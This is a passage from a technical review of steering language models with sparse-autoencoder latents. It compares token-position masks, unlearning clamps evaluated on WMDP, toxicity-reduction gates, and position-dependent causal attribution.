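| Qwen3 8B | 4.12 | 4.86 | 3.24 | 13.5 | 17.8 | 8.6 |

DSPA improves five of the six scores and changes MMLU by less than one point. Wedgwood and colleagues edit only active latents to avoid introducing out-of-context activations, but this restriction has no effect in these runs. If z_j is zero, the formula returns max(−0.2 M_t, 0), which is also zero, so an inactive latent stays inactive with or without the restriction. The gains must come from the choice of latents and the size of the step. The fixed-set baseline doesn't test the restriction either, because it edits different latents.

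Restricting edits to tokens where the latent fires would matter when raising latents, since otherwise every selected latent would gain 0.2 M_t at every token. Wedgwood and colleagues tried raising latents associated with preferred responses, but always with this restriction. Raising alone worked poorly on both Gemma models. Large steps did much more harm when the edit raised some latents and lowered others than when it only lowered them, probably because raised latents have no upper limit. The restriction therefore doesn't prevent damage from steps that are too large.

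### What can trigger an edit

For edits other than ablation, researchers have to decide what turns the mask on. Existing work uses three triggers, with θ and τ as thresholds.

| Trigger | Mask |
|---|---|
| The edited latent fires at this token | m_t = 1 if z_t > θ |
| Another latent fires at this token | m_t = 1 if that latent's activation at t is above θ |
| The whole sequence looks relevant | m_t = 1 at every token if the share of firing tokens is above τ |

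A sequence trigger applies a full mask to selected texts, editing every token in them. In the bridge phrase, the latent fires on three of the five tokens (60%), so a trigger set at 50% would edit all five, including "The" and "opened", where the latent doesn't fire.

Each layer processes the whole prompt at once, so a program can count the prompt tokens where the latent fires at one layer and then edit any of them, even the first, before the next layer runs. During decoding, it can count only the tokens written so far, and it can't change the stored results for earlier tokens without recomputing them.

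### Unlearning with negative clamps

Machine unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. A common test is the set of 1,273 four-option questions on hazardous biology in the WMDP benchmark. In an early attempt, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) clamped biology latents to a negative value wherever they fired.

The first test used one latent in Gemma 2B, which fires on text about natural selection and adaptation, and one question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats. Ablating the latent had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the correct answer, A, a probability above 99%. That probability began to fall when the latent was clamped to between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model chose C with equal confidence. Scores on unrelated subjects held steady down to a clamp of −30. Ablation, which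 needs no mask over token positions, was too weak, so the choice of positions became important.

On this question, the latent fired mainly on the text of option A, the correct answer, so the clamp disturbed that option far more than the others. The model may have kept the knowledge and rejected A because the clamp damaged its text. The clamp also worked for 19 of the 24 possible orders of the options, which either lost knowledge or damaged text could explain. Clamping the latent at every token would disturb the four options more evenly and could help distinguish between these explanations.

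Farrell and colleagues tested whether the direction of the edit matters once the trigger has chosen the tokens. They kept the biology latents as triggers but clamped randomly chosen latents instead. On Gemma 2 2B, this caused much less forgetting and a larger increase in loss than clamping the biology latents did. On the older Gemma 2B, the random directions worked as well as those of the biology latents, so disturbing the activations at the right tokens seems to have been enough.

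Using more latents also applies the edit to more tokens. Their selection discards latents that fire on more than a set share of ordinary tokens, for example 1%. With that limit, an edit using 10 latents could affect up to 10% of ordinary tokens, and one using 50 latents could affect up to 50%. They concluded that the side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text.

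Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried two changes on Gemma 2 2B. Clamp Prime raises the firing threshold slightly. Refusal Clamp waits for any of ten hazardous-biology latents to rise above 0.05, then clamps a different latent, labelled as refusal, to −500. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 25%.

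| Method | WMDP biology (lower is better) | MMLU subset (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 |

Refusal Clamp causes the most forgetting and reduces general ability the most. If the latent's label is right, a negative clamp makes the model less likely to refuse, so refusal can't explain the wrong answers. As with the random directions on Gemma 2B, the wrong answers may result from a large disturbance at the right tokens.

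In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) use a sequence trigger they call dynamic guardrails. They measure the share of tokens at which any selected latent fires. If the share is higher than in 95% of ordinary texts, they clamp all the selected latents to a large negative value at every token. They tested this on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using only questions that the unedited model answers correctly in every order of the options. The table shows each method's lowest WMDP score among settings that kept at least 99% accuracy on MMLU.

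| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU subset |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100 | 100 |
| Negative clamp where latents fire | 59.2 | 99.0 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6 | 99.3 |

The guardrails cause far more forgetting at the same level of retained ability. They also did well when the knowledge to be forgotten overlapped with the knowledge to be retained. In a test of forgetting the Harry Potter books while retaining a fan wiki about them, the score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score for the wiki rose from 35.3 to 37.1. Word-for-word recall of the books fell less, from 15.8 to 8.7.

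Part of the advantage in the table comes from better latents, since Muhamed and colleagues select them differently. They therefore compared the two triggers on latents chosen by their own method. Clamping wherever a latent fired removed the knowledge at strengths above 100 but lowered the MMLU score, while the guardrails kept it above 99%.

This comparison still changes both which texts are edited and which tokens are edited within them. The guardrails edit fewer texts, but they edit every token in the texts they flag, including tokens where the latents are inactive. Clamping the latents only where they fire in flagged texts would show whether editing the other tokens helps. Muhamed and colleagues also prove that a sequence trigger can leave ordinary texts unedited without missing hazardous ones, provided that no hazardous text has a share of firing tokens between zero and the threshold.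 The proof is about the number of edited texts, so it doesn't show how much each text changes.

### Three masks for reducing toxicity

*Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compares three masks for choosing which tokens to edit. The edit subtracts the decoder directions of latents linked to profanity and insults, at 0.5 to 2.5 times each latent's highest activation. It covers every token, every token of inputs where one of these latents fires, or only the tokens where one fires. GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B continue 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and a classifier scores the toxicity of the next 20 tokens.

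On GPT-2, editing every token at layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 or more, but nearly all continuations were incoherent at strengths of 1.5 or more. Editing only the tokens where the latent fired largely preserved fluency but left toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than the input trigger did.

The choice of mask mattered less on Gemma. Editing every token at a strength of 2.5 reduced toxicity to 0.11, and both conditional masks were nearly as effective. The firing rule worked better than the input trigger at layer 20 but worse at layer 10. Fluency stayed roughly normal under almost every setting. Ablation was much weaker in both models, reducing toxicity by about 0.14 on GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 on Gemma.

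But the three masks don't use the same latents. For the full mask, Goyal and colleagues report the single latent that worked best. The input trigger uses the most active of the latents that fire, and the firing rule uses all of them. The firing rule also steers less in total at equal strength, so its better fluency on GPT-2 may just reflect a weaker edit. Comparing fluency at equal toxicity would be a fairer test.

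How well the firing rule worked also depended on how the latents were chosen. The results above are for the latents that fired on the most tokens in a list of toxic terms. When latents were instead chosen by their highest activation on the list, toxicity was 0.1 to 0.2 higher with the firing rule than with the input trigger in both models.

### A latent may fire too late

The main objection to the firing rule is that an edit at position t can affect only the tokens after t. Suppose the model is about to write "The Golden Gate Bridge" in reply to a prompt that never mentions bridges. The latent is inactive at "The", so a negative clamp applied only where it fires does nothing there, and the model writes "Golden". The edit starts at "Golden" and can at best change the next word. Clamping at every position would act earlier, at the last prompt token and at "The". Ablation has this weakness under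 either rule, because setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing.

The problem is smaller when the prompt already contains the subject, because the latent then fires in the prompt and attention carries the edit forward to the reply. WMDP questions already contain the hazardous topic, and the model only has to choose a letter. Good unlearning scores on WMDP therefore don't show that editing only where the latent fires can stop a model from raising a subject unprompted.

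In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) provide indirect evidence on timing. In their tasks, a model predicts a particular word, such as "he" or "she". They select a latent by its activation either on that word or at the position just before it, then steer with the latent's decoder direction. They measure the average change in the word's probability when steering towards and away from it.

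Latents selected at the word itself changed the probability by 5.0 percentage points on average, and those selected just before it by 7.5 points. The benefit of selecting before the word was large in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B but absent in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. The latents selected before the word were worse at detecting it in all ten models.

Drechsel and Herbold vary where they select latents, not where they edit them, so their results don't test the rule of editing only where a latent fires. They do suggest a tradeoff between detecting a word accurately and editing in time. The latents that best detect a word often fire only once it is already in the text, which is too late to trigger the edit. Latents active one position earlier could trigger it in time, but they would miss more cases or raise more false alarms.

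A detector can be accurate without detecting problems early. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) use latents to find answers that contradict or go beyond the documents a model was given. They take each latent's highest activation over all the answer's tokens and train a small classifier on these values. On one benchmark, the classifier ranks a random unfaithful answer above a random faithful one 84% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 90% of the time for Llama 2 13B.

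The highest activation doesn't show where a latent fired, so a latent that fires three words after a false date counts as much as one that fires before it. The detector's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the latents give advance warning. Late firing does no harm in Xiong and colleagues' method, which runs the detector after the answer is complete and then warns the model or marks doubtful tokens so that it can revise.

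An edit during generation has other options. One is to keep the mask on once the latent has fired:

m_t = 1 if z_s > θ at any s ≤ t

This protects the rest of the reply but not the first unwanted word. A program could also delete that word, return to the previous position and generate again with the edit on, or it could use a trigger that tends to come earlier. Many of the latents that DSPA lowers seem to respond to lead-in phrases, such as polite openings, which come before the content they introduce.

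### Choosing the firing threshold

The intervention can edit every token where the latent is active, or skip weak activations by setting a threshold θ above zero. Goyal and colleagues tried five values of θ from 0.1 to 0.9 and found no significant differences. They define θ as a fraction of the latent's highest activation, but their explanation treats 0.1 as close to zero. If θ is an absolute value, the test covers only a small part of the range, since strong activations often exceed 10. If it is a fraction, the result is more surprising and suggests that editing the tokens with strong activations produces most of the effect.

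The program should also read the latent's value after the dictionary applies its cut-off. Khoriaty and colleagues raised their threshold because they found that latents are rarely exactly zero. This is hard to reconcile with Gemma Scope's dictionaries, which set most latents to exactly zero at each token, so the team may have read the values before the cut-off. The trigger formula that Goyal and colleagues print also omits the encoder's bias and cut-off. Such a trigger can switch on at tokens where the latent doesn't fire, and raising θ then partly corrects the error.

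Sequence triggers need a second threshold. Muhamed and colleagues found that a threshold above the 95th percentile of ordinary texts missed more hazardous questions, while one below the 90th caused more side effects. At the 95th percentile, the guardrails still flag about one ordinary text in 20 and clamp every token in it. A trigger that needs only one firing token is more fragile, because a false activation at BOS would switch it on for every input. Researchers can also set θ so that the edit applies to a fixed share of tokens.

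### How edits change where a latent fires

If researchers edit a single layer and the text is fixed, they can compute the whole mask from unedited activations, because the edit affects other tokens only in later layers. The proof by Muhamed and colleagues assumes that both triggers use unedited activations.

In a generated reply, a positive clamp can reinforce itself because it makes the latent's subject more likely, the latent fires on the new words, and the clamp applies again. A successful negative clamp prevents the words that trigger it, so it stops applying and the subject may return later.

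Edits at several layers interact even when the text is fixed. Suppressing a bridge latent in layer 10 could keep a related latent in layer 20 from firing, so the edit planned for layer 20 would never happen. Running the unedited model on the same text and taking every mask from that run would prevent this, but would take roughly twice the compute.

Two latents in the same layer can interact too, if the program edits one before reading the other. Adding direction d_i, scaled by a, changes latent j's pre-activation by a (w_j · d_i). With a = 50 and w_j · d_i = 0.1, the change is 5, which could make latent j fire where it was inactive. Reading every latent before making any edit avoids the problem.

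## Choosing which generated tokens to edit under a fixed budget

Position rules usually differ in both how many tokens they edit and which ones. With a firing rule, for example, the number of edits depends on the text. A fixed budget, such as one generated token in five, makes rules easier to compare because they then differ only in which tokens they edit.

### What to keep equal

Which of two position rules looks better can depend on whether researchers compare them at the same strength per token, at the same strength and the same number of edited tokens, or with the strength retuned for each rule.

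Suppose rule A edits 40 tokens of a reply and rule B edits 10. At strength 1, each edit by rule A raises a concept score by 1 point, and each edit by rule B raises it by 3. Each edit's effect is proportional to its strength, and its damage equals the strength squared.

| Kept equal | Rule A | Rule B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 per token | 40 | 30 | A |
| Strength 1 and 10 tokens each | 10 | 30 | B |
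| Total damage of 40, strength retuned | 40 (strength 1) | 60 (strength 2) | B |

If each edit by rule B did four times as much damage, its retuned strength would be 1 and rule A would win the last comparison too. Comparing the rules at the same strength and with the same number of edited tokens isolates the effect of which tokens are chosen. Retuning the strength for each rule shows which works better in practice, where the strengths can differ.

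The suitable steering strength can vary greatly with which tokens are edited. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* reports the lowest strength at which most outputs became corrupted, though it used steering vectors made from contrasting examples rather than dictionary latents. On a Gemma model, this strength was 3 for all tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 50 for either the last prompt token or all output tokens. On a Llama model, the corresponding strengths were 3, 5, 80 and 80. The number of edits alone doesn't explain these differences, because editing all output tokens (up to 32) gave the same result as editing only the last prompt token.

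### Random gating

The simplest way to meet a budget is to choose tokens at random. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested this with dictionary latents in *A Coin Flip Per Token*. For each latent, they subtracted its average activation on neutral texts from its average on texts with the target behaviour, such as toxicity. They then added up the decoder directions of the ten latents with the largest differences, scaled the sum to length 1, and used this pooled direction v for additive steering with strength a.

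The random gate sets m_t to 1 with probability p, independently at each token. It uses no information about the text, so it is a good control for gates that do.

Eshraghi and colleagues compare it with a block gate, which decides at random, once per reply, whether to edit the first 32 or 64 tokens or none at all. The table gives some of the results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Gate | Reply tokens edited | Toxicity reduction | Gain in fear probability |
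|---|---|---|---|
| Random, p = 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Random, p = 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 64 tokens, p = 0.5 | 26% | 0.108 | 0.092 |
| First 32 tokens, p = 0.9 | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |

At p = 0.5, the random gate beats the 64-token block on both tasks, but it edits nearly twice as many tokens. At p = 0.3, where it edits about as many tokens as the block, the random gate still does better on toxicity but does worse on fear. The 32-token block does slightly better than the p = 0.3 gate on both tasks, by roughly one standard deviation.

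The block gate's average results also understate the effect of always editing the opening, because at p = 0.5 the coin flip leaves about half the replies unedited. Doubling the 64-token results to estimate the effect in the edited replies gives a toxicity reduction of about 0.22 and a fear gain of about 0.18, with 52% of their tokens edited. The random gate reduces toxicity by 0.24 and increases fear by 0.11 with 49% of tokens edited. Always editing the opening may therefore reduce toxicity about as much as random editing and increase fear more, which would fit the lasting effects of short prefixes in Zhu and Zhu's experiments.

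How much of the steering effect remains when fewer tokens are edited depends on the task. On Llama 3.1 8B, editing half the tokens at random kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from editing every token. On Gemma 2 2B, editing half at random produced only 43% as much fear as editing about 90% of the tokens.

These comparisons all use one strength per task, which the researchers chose while editing every token. When they retuned the strength for fear at each value of p, the best strength rose as the share of edited tokens fell. The fixed-strength results therefore probably understate what editing a few tokens can do.

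### The projection gate

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, tested whether an informed choice beats a random one. For each model and target, they fixed the direction, layer and strength, and compared the gates at equal shares of edited tokens. Their projection gate, which they call Contrastive Feature Projection, gives each token a score s_t for how well its activation already matches the goal:

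s_t = h_t · v to elicit a behaviour, or s_t = −h_t · v to suppress it

m_t = 1 if s_t ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold τ sets the share of tokens that the gate edits. The gate edits the least aligned tokens, on the reasoning that editing a token that already matches the goal would help little.

The tokens that the gate edits depend on the goal. Suppose the budget is two tokens and the projections h_t · v for the tokens in "The Golden Gate Bridge opened" are 1, 4, 6, 9 and 2. To suppress the subject, the gate edits "Gate" and "Bridge", where the unwanted latents are most active. To promote it, the gate edits "The" and "opened", where the wanted latents are least active.

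For suppression, the projection gate therefore works much like a firing rule with a budget. For elicitation, it edits the tokens that a firing rule would skip, so it can introduce a subject that the text doesn't contain.

The gate only approximately picks out the tokens where the unwanted latents fire, because it uses decoder directions and never runs the encoder. With a large budget, it also selects tokens where they don't fire. If the latents fire at 10% of tokens, a 50% budget includes at least four non-firing tokens for every firing one. The ranking among non-firing tokens depends on what else in the activation points along or against v.

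### The feedback gate by hand

The projection gate looks only at the current token. The feedback gate, or Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering, also takes recent tokens into account. It first expresses the score in standard deviations σ from its average μ on calibration texts, and then computes how far the token falls short of a target level s*:

ŝ_t = (s_t − μ) / σ

e_t = s* − ŝ_t

Next it updates a running average of this error and turns both into a probability:

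ē_t = (1 − β) ē_(t−1) + β e_t

p_t = p_0 + κ_p e_t + κ_i ē_t, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Finally, the gate edits the token with probability p_t. Eshraghi and colleagues use s* = 0.75, κ_p = 1, κ_i = 0.2 and β = 0.2, and tune p_0 to meet the budget. This value of β makes the average cover roughly the last five tokens. The example below uses p_0 = −0.2 and invented scores.

| Token | ŝ_t | e_t | ē_t | p_t |
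|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.180 | 0.336 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.344 | 0.869 |
| 4 | 1.25 | −0.50 | 0.175 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.348 |

At token 2, for example, the average is 0.8 × 0.100 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.180, and the probability is −0.2 + 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.180 = 0.336.

With these settings, the gate responds mostly to the current token. Tokens 1, 2 and 5 have the same error and differ only in what came before, and their probabilities differ by less than 3 percentage points. If the error stayed at 0.50 indefinitely, the probability would rise only to 0.40. An appendix to the paper compares a steady error with one of the same size that changes sign at every token. With the published settings, the appendix's formulas give the steady error only about 17% more weight.

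### The other gates and the results

The comparison includes four simpler gates, each tuned to the same budget:

| Gate | Edits token t when |
|---|---|
| Random | a coin with probability p comes up heads |
| Entropy | the model was uncertain when it chose token t |
| Entropy rise | that uncertainty was much higher than one step earlier |
| Reconstruction error | the relative error ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖ / ‖h_t‖ is low |

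The reconstruction-error gate edits tokens that the dictionary represents well. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The entropy gates use the criterion from *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), but not the rest of that method.

Eshraghi and colleagues tested the gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, editing at the 16th layer to reduce toxicity, increase fear or increase sadness. For each goal, they used 100 prompts to tune the gates and 300 others for evaluation. They tuned with the edits switched on because steering changes the later text that some gates respond to. On the evaluation prompts, every gate's share of edited tokens stayed within 4 percentage points of its target.

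The projection and feedback gates changed behaviour most in all six combinations of model and target. At the smallest budgets, they had two to three times the effect of the random and entropy gates. With about half the tokens edited, the feedback gate kept 89% to 92% of the full effect on the emotion targets.

The researchers also steered the models on 200 general instructions from AlpacaEval. Two judge models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered reply with the unsteered one. The table gives the results for Gemma with half the tokens edited. A win rate above 50% means the judge preferred the steered replies. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable, which usually makes it more fluent.

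| Gate | Toxicity: perplexity | Toxicity: win rates | Fear: perplexity | Fear: win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.0 | – | 23.0 | – |
| Full steering | 41.2 | 43.2, 44.9 | 48.6 | 38.4, 39.6 |
| Random | 30.2 | 50.1, 52.3 | 33.1 | 40.7, 44.7 |
| Entropy | 28.1 | 54.0, 54.0 | 31.9 | 42.6, 45.7 |
| Entropy rise | 29.4 | 50.8, 55.0 | 33.5 | 38.2, 40.7 |
| Reconstruction error | 27.0 | 53.4, 54.7 | 30.2 | 47.3, 47.1 |
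| Projection | 24.5 | 57.1, 56.4 | 27.1 | 46.9, 46.8 |
| Feedback | 23.9 | 56.2, 55.6 | 25.4 | 44.6, 46.2 |

Editing a random half of the tokens removes more than half of the rise in perplexity, and the projection and feedback gates remove most of the rest. These two gates have a smaller lead over random editing in win rates. With fear steering, the reconstruction-error gate does as well as either of them, and both judges prefer the unsteered replies to those from every gate.

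Recent history adds less than the current token. In a separate test on Gemma with half the tokens edited and replies of up to 64 tokens, a constant editing probability reduced toxicity by 0.12. Using only the current error increased the reduction to 0.21, and adding the running average increased it to 0.24. The standard deviations were about 0.02 over three seeds, so there is only tentative evidence that the running average helps.

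### Equal strength, unequal edits

Eshraghi and colleagues attribute the differences between gates to the choice of tokens alone. But the nominal strength differs from the size of the edit that reaches the model, because two corrections alter each edit. One restores the activation's original length, and the other limits its projection on v to the range from 0 to 40. Every gate uses the same corrections and the same penalty on repeated words, but their effect depends on the token.

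The next table uses Gemma's published strengths with invented projections, and ignores the length correction.

| Target | Projection before | After adding a | After the limit | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity, a = −35 | 50 | 15 | 15 | −35 |
| Less toxicity, a = −35 | 5 | −30 | 0 | −5 |
| More fear, a = 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | +30 |
| More fear, a = 30 | 25 | 55 | 40 | +15 |

In each pair, the projection gate would edit the token in the upper row, which receives the full edit. The random gate also edits tokens like those in the lower rows, where the limit cancels much of the edit. With toxicity steering, a negative projection would rise to zero, which is the wrong direction. So even when both gates edit the same number of tokens at the same strength, the projection gate can make a larger total edit, which may explain part of its stronger effect on behaviour.

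Larger edits would not explain its lower perplexity, but in the toxicity test, editing fewer tokens might. The researchers report the share of tokens actually edited for the toxicity and emotion prompts, but not for AlpacaEval. A threshold that selects half the tokens after toxic prompts could select far fewer in replies to ordinary instructions, where toxicity latents rarely fire, while the random gate would still edit half. This objection applies less to the fear results, because the researchers calibrated those gates on neutral prompts. The projection and feedback gates have the lowest perplexity there too.

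The corrections themselves have a large effect. When Eshraghi and colleagues switched on all three in a Gemma toxicity test in the July paper, perplexity fell from about 82 to 30. They argue that this doesn't weaken steering because both conditions apply the same edit, but the limit on the projection changes the edit, and they don't report the behavioural effect with and without the corrections. Restoring the original length may also suit some gates better than others. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* finds that, at high strengths, letting the length grow modestly can substantially reduce perplexity. That paper also makes comparisons fairer by adjusting fixed-strength methods to the same average concept score before comparing their side effects.

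To separate the effect of position from that of edit size, researchers could measure the average change in the activation under each gate and match it across gates. They could also retune the strength for each gate and budget. The November comparison uses the same strength for every gate, although the July results suggest that smaller budgets need stronger edits. Retuning could narrow or widen the projection gate's lead at small budgets.

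Another limitation is that both models are base models, which continue text and have no training as assistants. When asked how to become an author, the unsteered Gemma model wrote that it had been writing for a while but didn't know how to get published. A win rate against replies like this is weak evidence about how steering would affect a useful assistant. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that instruction tuning makes models resistant to activation steering, and notes that several studies have found perplexity an unreliable measure of text quality.

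Pooling ten latents also limits what the results show about any one of them. A token can have a low score on the pooled direction even though one of the ten latents fires there, so a gate for a single latent would need to be tested separately.

### What the stability proof covers

The feedback loop between a gate's edits and its later decisions could swing between too much and too little steering. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the feedback gate is stable in a simplified model, in which the next token's alignment is

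ŝ_(t+1) = φ ŝ_t + (1 − φ) b + g m_t + noise

Here φ is the share of alignment that carries over from one token to the next, b is the level without steering, and g is the push from one edit. The loop is stable if

0 ≤ φ − g κ_p < 1 and 0 ≤ g κ_i < (2 − β)(1 + φ − g κ_p) / β

With the published settings, both conditions hold whenever g, the amount one edit shifts the next token's alignment, is no larger than φ, the share of alignment that carries over. The paper doesn't estimate g or φ for either language model, so it is unclear whether g is no larger than φ in either one.

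In the stable case, the average error settles at a value proportional to

1 / (1 − φ + g(κ_p + κ_i))

The running average makes this error smaller but never removes it. If φ and g are both 0.5, setting κ_i to 0.2 instead of 0 reduces the error by 9%. This comparison keeps p_0 fixed, but the experiments retune it for every setting, so the formula doesn't predict which gate will perform best. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) applies similar theory to the strength of steering instead of its timing. It shows that several common steering methods leave a lasting error, and proposes a more elaborate controller.

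The proof also assumes that p_t stays strictly between 0 and 1. With κ_p = 1, this range spans one standard deviation of alignment. If alignment is normally distributed with that standard deviation and the budget is half the tokens, p_t falls within the range at only about 38% of tokens, even without the history term. At the other tokens, p_t is 0 or 1, so the gate's decision is deterministic.

Treating the push g as constant is also a simplification. Because the gate reads the same layer it edits, an edit can affect later alignment scores only by changing which tokens the model generates. Many edits will leave the next token unchanged and give no push, while a few may change the rest of the reply.

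### Why the evidence on entropy conflicts

The entropy gates did poorly at small budgets in the November comparison, but Hu and colleagues found that an entropy gate was best across nearly the whole range of budgets. They compared it with random, opening-token and attention-based gates on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Editing only the opening worked well for safety at small budgets, but did worse on general helpfulness. Their method uses a second model to score the most likely next tokens and then adjusts those tokens' probabilities, rather than editing activations.

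Timing may explain much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues intervene on the uncertain choice itself. A gate on middle-layer edits has to be set before the model computes its next-token probabilities, so Eshraghi and colleagues use the entropy from the previous step. By the time they edit, the model has already chosen the uncertain token, so the edit can only affect later tokens.

Running the uncertain position a second time avoids the delay. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this on mathematics problems in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*. When next-token entropy exceeds a threshold, their system deletes the stored keys and values for that position, edits its activation and computes the next token again. Each edit requires an extra forward pass for one token. The edit directions come from a probe trained to predict entropy, not from dictionary latents.

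They compared positions on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with edits of nearly the same size. The table gives the results on 500 problems.

| Edited positions | Median edits per solution | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 74.2% |
| High entropy | 5 | 76.0% |
| Start of a reasoning step | 6 | 73.8% |
| Every token | 488 | 74.0% |

The high-entropy and reasoning-step rules edit almost the same number of tokens at almost the same strength, so comparing them comes close to testing position alone. Adding a fixed steering vector only at the high-entropy tokens also reached 76.0%, so the gain doesn't depend on the probe's more elaborate directions.

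The gain is small, though. Editing at high-entropy positions corrected 16 answers and made 7 correct ones wrong, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also chose the size of the edit using the same test problems. Lowering the entropy threshold raised the median number of edits to 15 and reduced accuracy to 73.2%, below that of the unsteered model.

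A fairer test of entropy for dictionary latents would use the same second pass and edit along a latent's decoder direction. The random and projection gates would also need the second pass. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the effect of which tokens are edited with the effect of when the edit is made.

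## How position choice changes conclusions about what a latent causes

Researchers test what a latent causes by editing it and measuring the change in the model's output. The same latent can appear important, useless or harmful, depending on the token positions where they edit it and how they combine the results.

### Effects at one position and at many

Let M be a number that describes the model's output, such as how strongly it prefers the right answer. The causal effect of an edit at a set of positions S is

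E(S) = M(edit at S) − M(no edit)

S can be one token, a span such as the question in a prompt, or every token.

Suppose a prompt asks which bridge is in San Francisco and offers the Golden Gate Bridge and Tower Bridge as options. A bridge latent fires in the question and in both options. Raising its activation at the correct option increases the preference for the correct answer by 0.6, raising it at the wrong option lowers the preference by 0.5, and raising it in the question adds 0.1. These effects sum to only 0.2 because the two large ones nearly cancel. The table compares this latent (A) with two others, using invented numbers.

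| Latent | Effects at single tokens | Sum | Sum of absolute effects | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6, −0.5, +0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B | +0.1 at 3 tokens | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | +0.1 at 20 tokens | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

Ranking latents by the sum of their effects across token positions puts A last because its positive and negative effects cancel. Summing absolute effects avoids the cancellation but still puts C first, although C has only a small effect at any one token.

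*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both problems in GPT-2 Small, using connections between components such as attention heads instead of dictionary latents. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Compared with ranking by absolute effects, letting effects cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections. Rankings made by one method from different samples of the data differed by only 3.9%. Using the largest effect at any position instead of the sum of absolute effects changed 17.5% of the list, against 3.6% between samples. Latents could have the same problems because the arithmetic is the same, but these figures do not measure how often.

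### Why single-position effects need not add up

Even a full list of single-position effects may not predict the result of editing those positions together. For two positions,

E({1, 2}) = E({1}) + E({2}) + interaction

The interaction is zero if the rest of the model responds linearly to the edits. Attention, normalisation and MLP blocks are all nonlinear, so the interaction is usually nonzero.

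Suppose a prompt mentions a bridge twice and the model needs only one mention to answer. Ablating the latent at either mention alone has no effect, but ablating it at both lowers the score by 1. The single effects sum to 0, while the joint effect is −1. If the model instead needs both mentions, ablating the latent at either one lowers the score by 1, and ablating it at both lowers the score no further. The single effects then sum to −2, while the joint effect is still −1.

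Researchers can detect this by also editing every position except one. In the first case, leaving either mention unedited restores the full score, so each mention is enough by itself.

### Pooled and position-specific attribution

Testing every latent at every token separately would take far too many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, gave an early method for doing this with latents. They compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is". If a latent has activation z_t at token t in the first prompt and z'_t in the second, the estimated effect of swapping in the second value is

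E({t}) ≈ (∂M/∂z_t) · (z'_t − z_t)

The derivative measures how quickly M changes as the latent's activation at that token rises. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all latents and tokens at once. When there is only one prompt, Marks and colleagues set z'_t to zero, which estimates the effect of ablation. The simple formula underestimates effects in the earliest layers, so in their experiments they use gradients from ten points between the two values.

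The simple estimate for several tokens is the sum of the estimates for each token, so it leaves out interactions between them. The ablation estimate is also zero wherever the latent is inactive, even if adding the latent's direction there would have a large effect.

Marks and colleagues treat the same latent at different positions as separate units when all prompts follow one template, because each position then has a consistent role, such as the subject of the sentence. They average each unit's effect over the prompts. When the prompts have no common structure, they sum each latent's effects over all positions in a prompt, then average over prompts. Effects with opposite signs at different positions can cancel in that sum.

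Keeping positions separate can show how information moves between tokens. In sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb must agree with "athlete". Marks and colleagues found latents in Pythia-70M that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others that detect the clause after the subject and help carry the subject's number to the end of that clause. A score pooled across positions could rank all these latents highly without showing that they act at different tokens.

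Pooling a latent's effects across token positions makes more sense when researchers plan to ablate the latent everywhere, because its total effect then matters more than where the effect arises. Marks and colleagues used pooled scores to improve a classifier that was meant to tell professors from nurses but had learned to rely on gender. After a person picked out the irrelevant latents and the researchers ablated them, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

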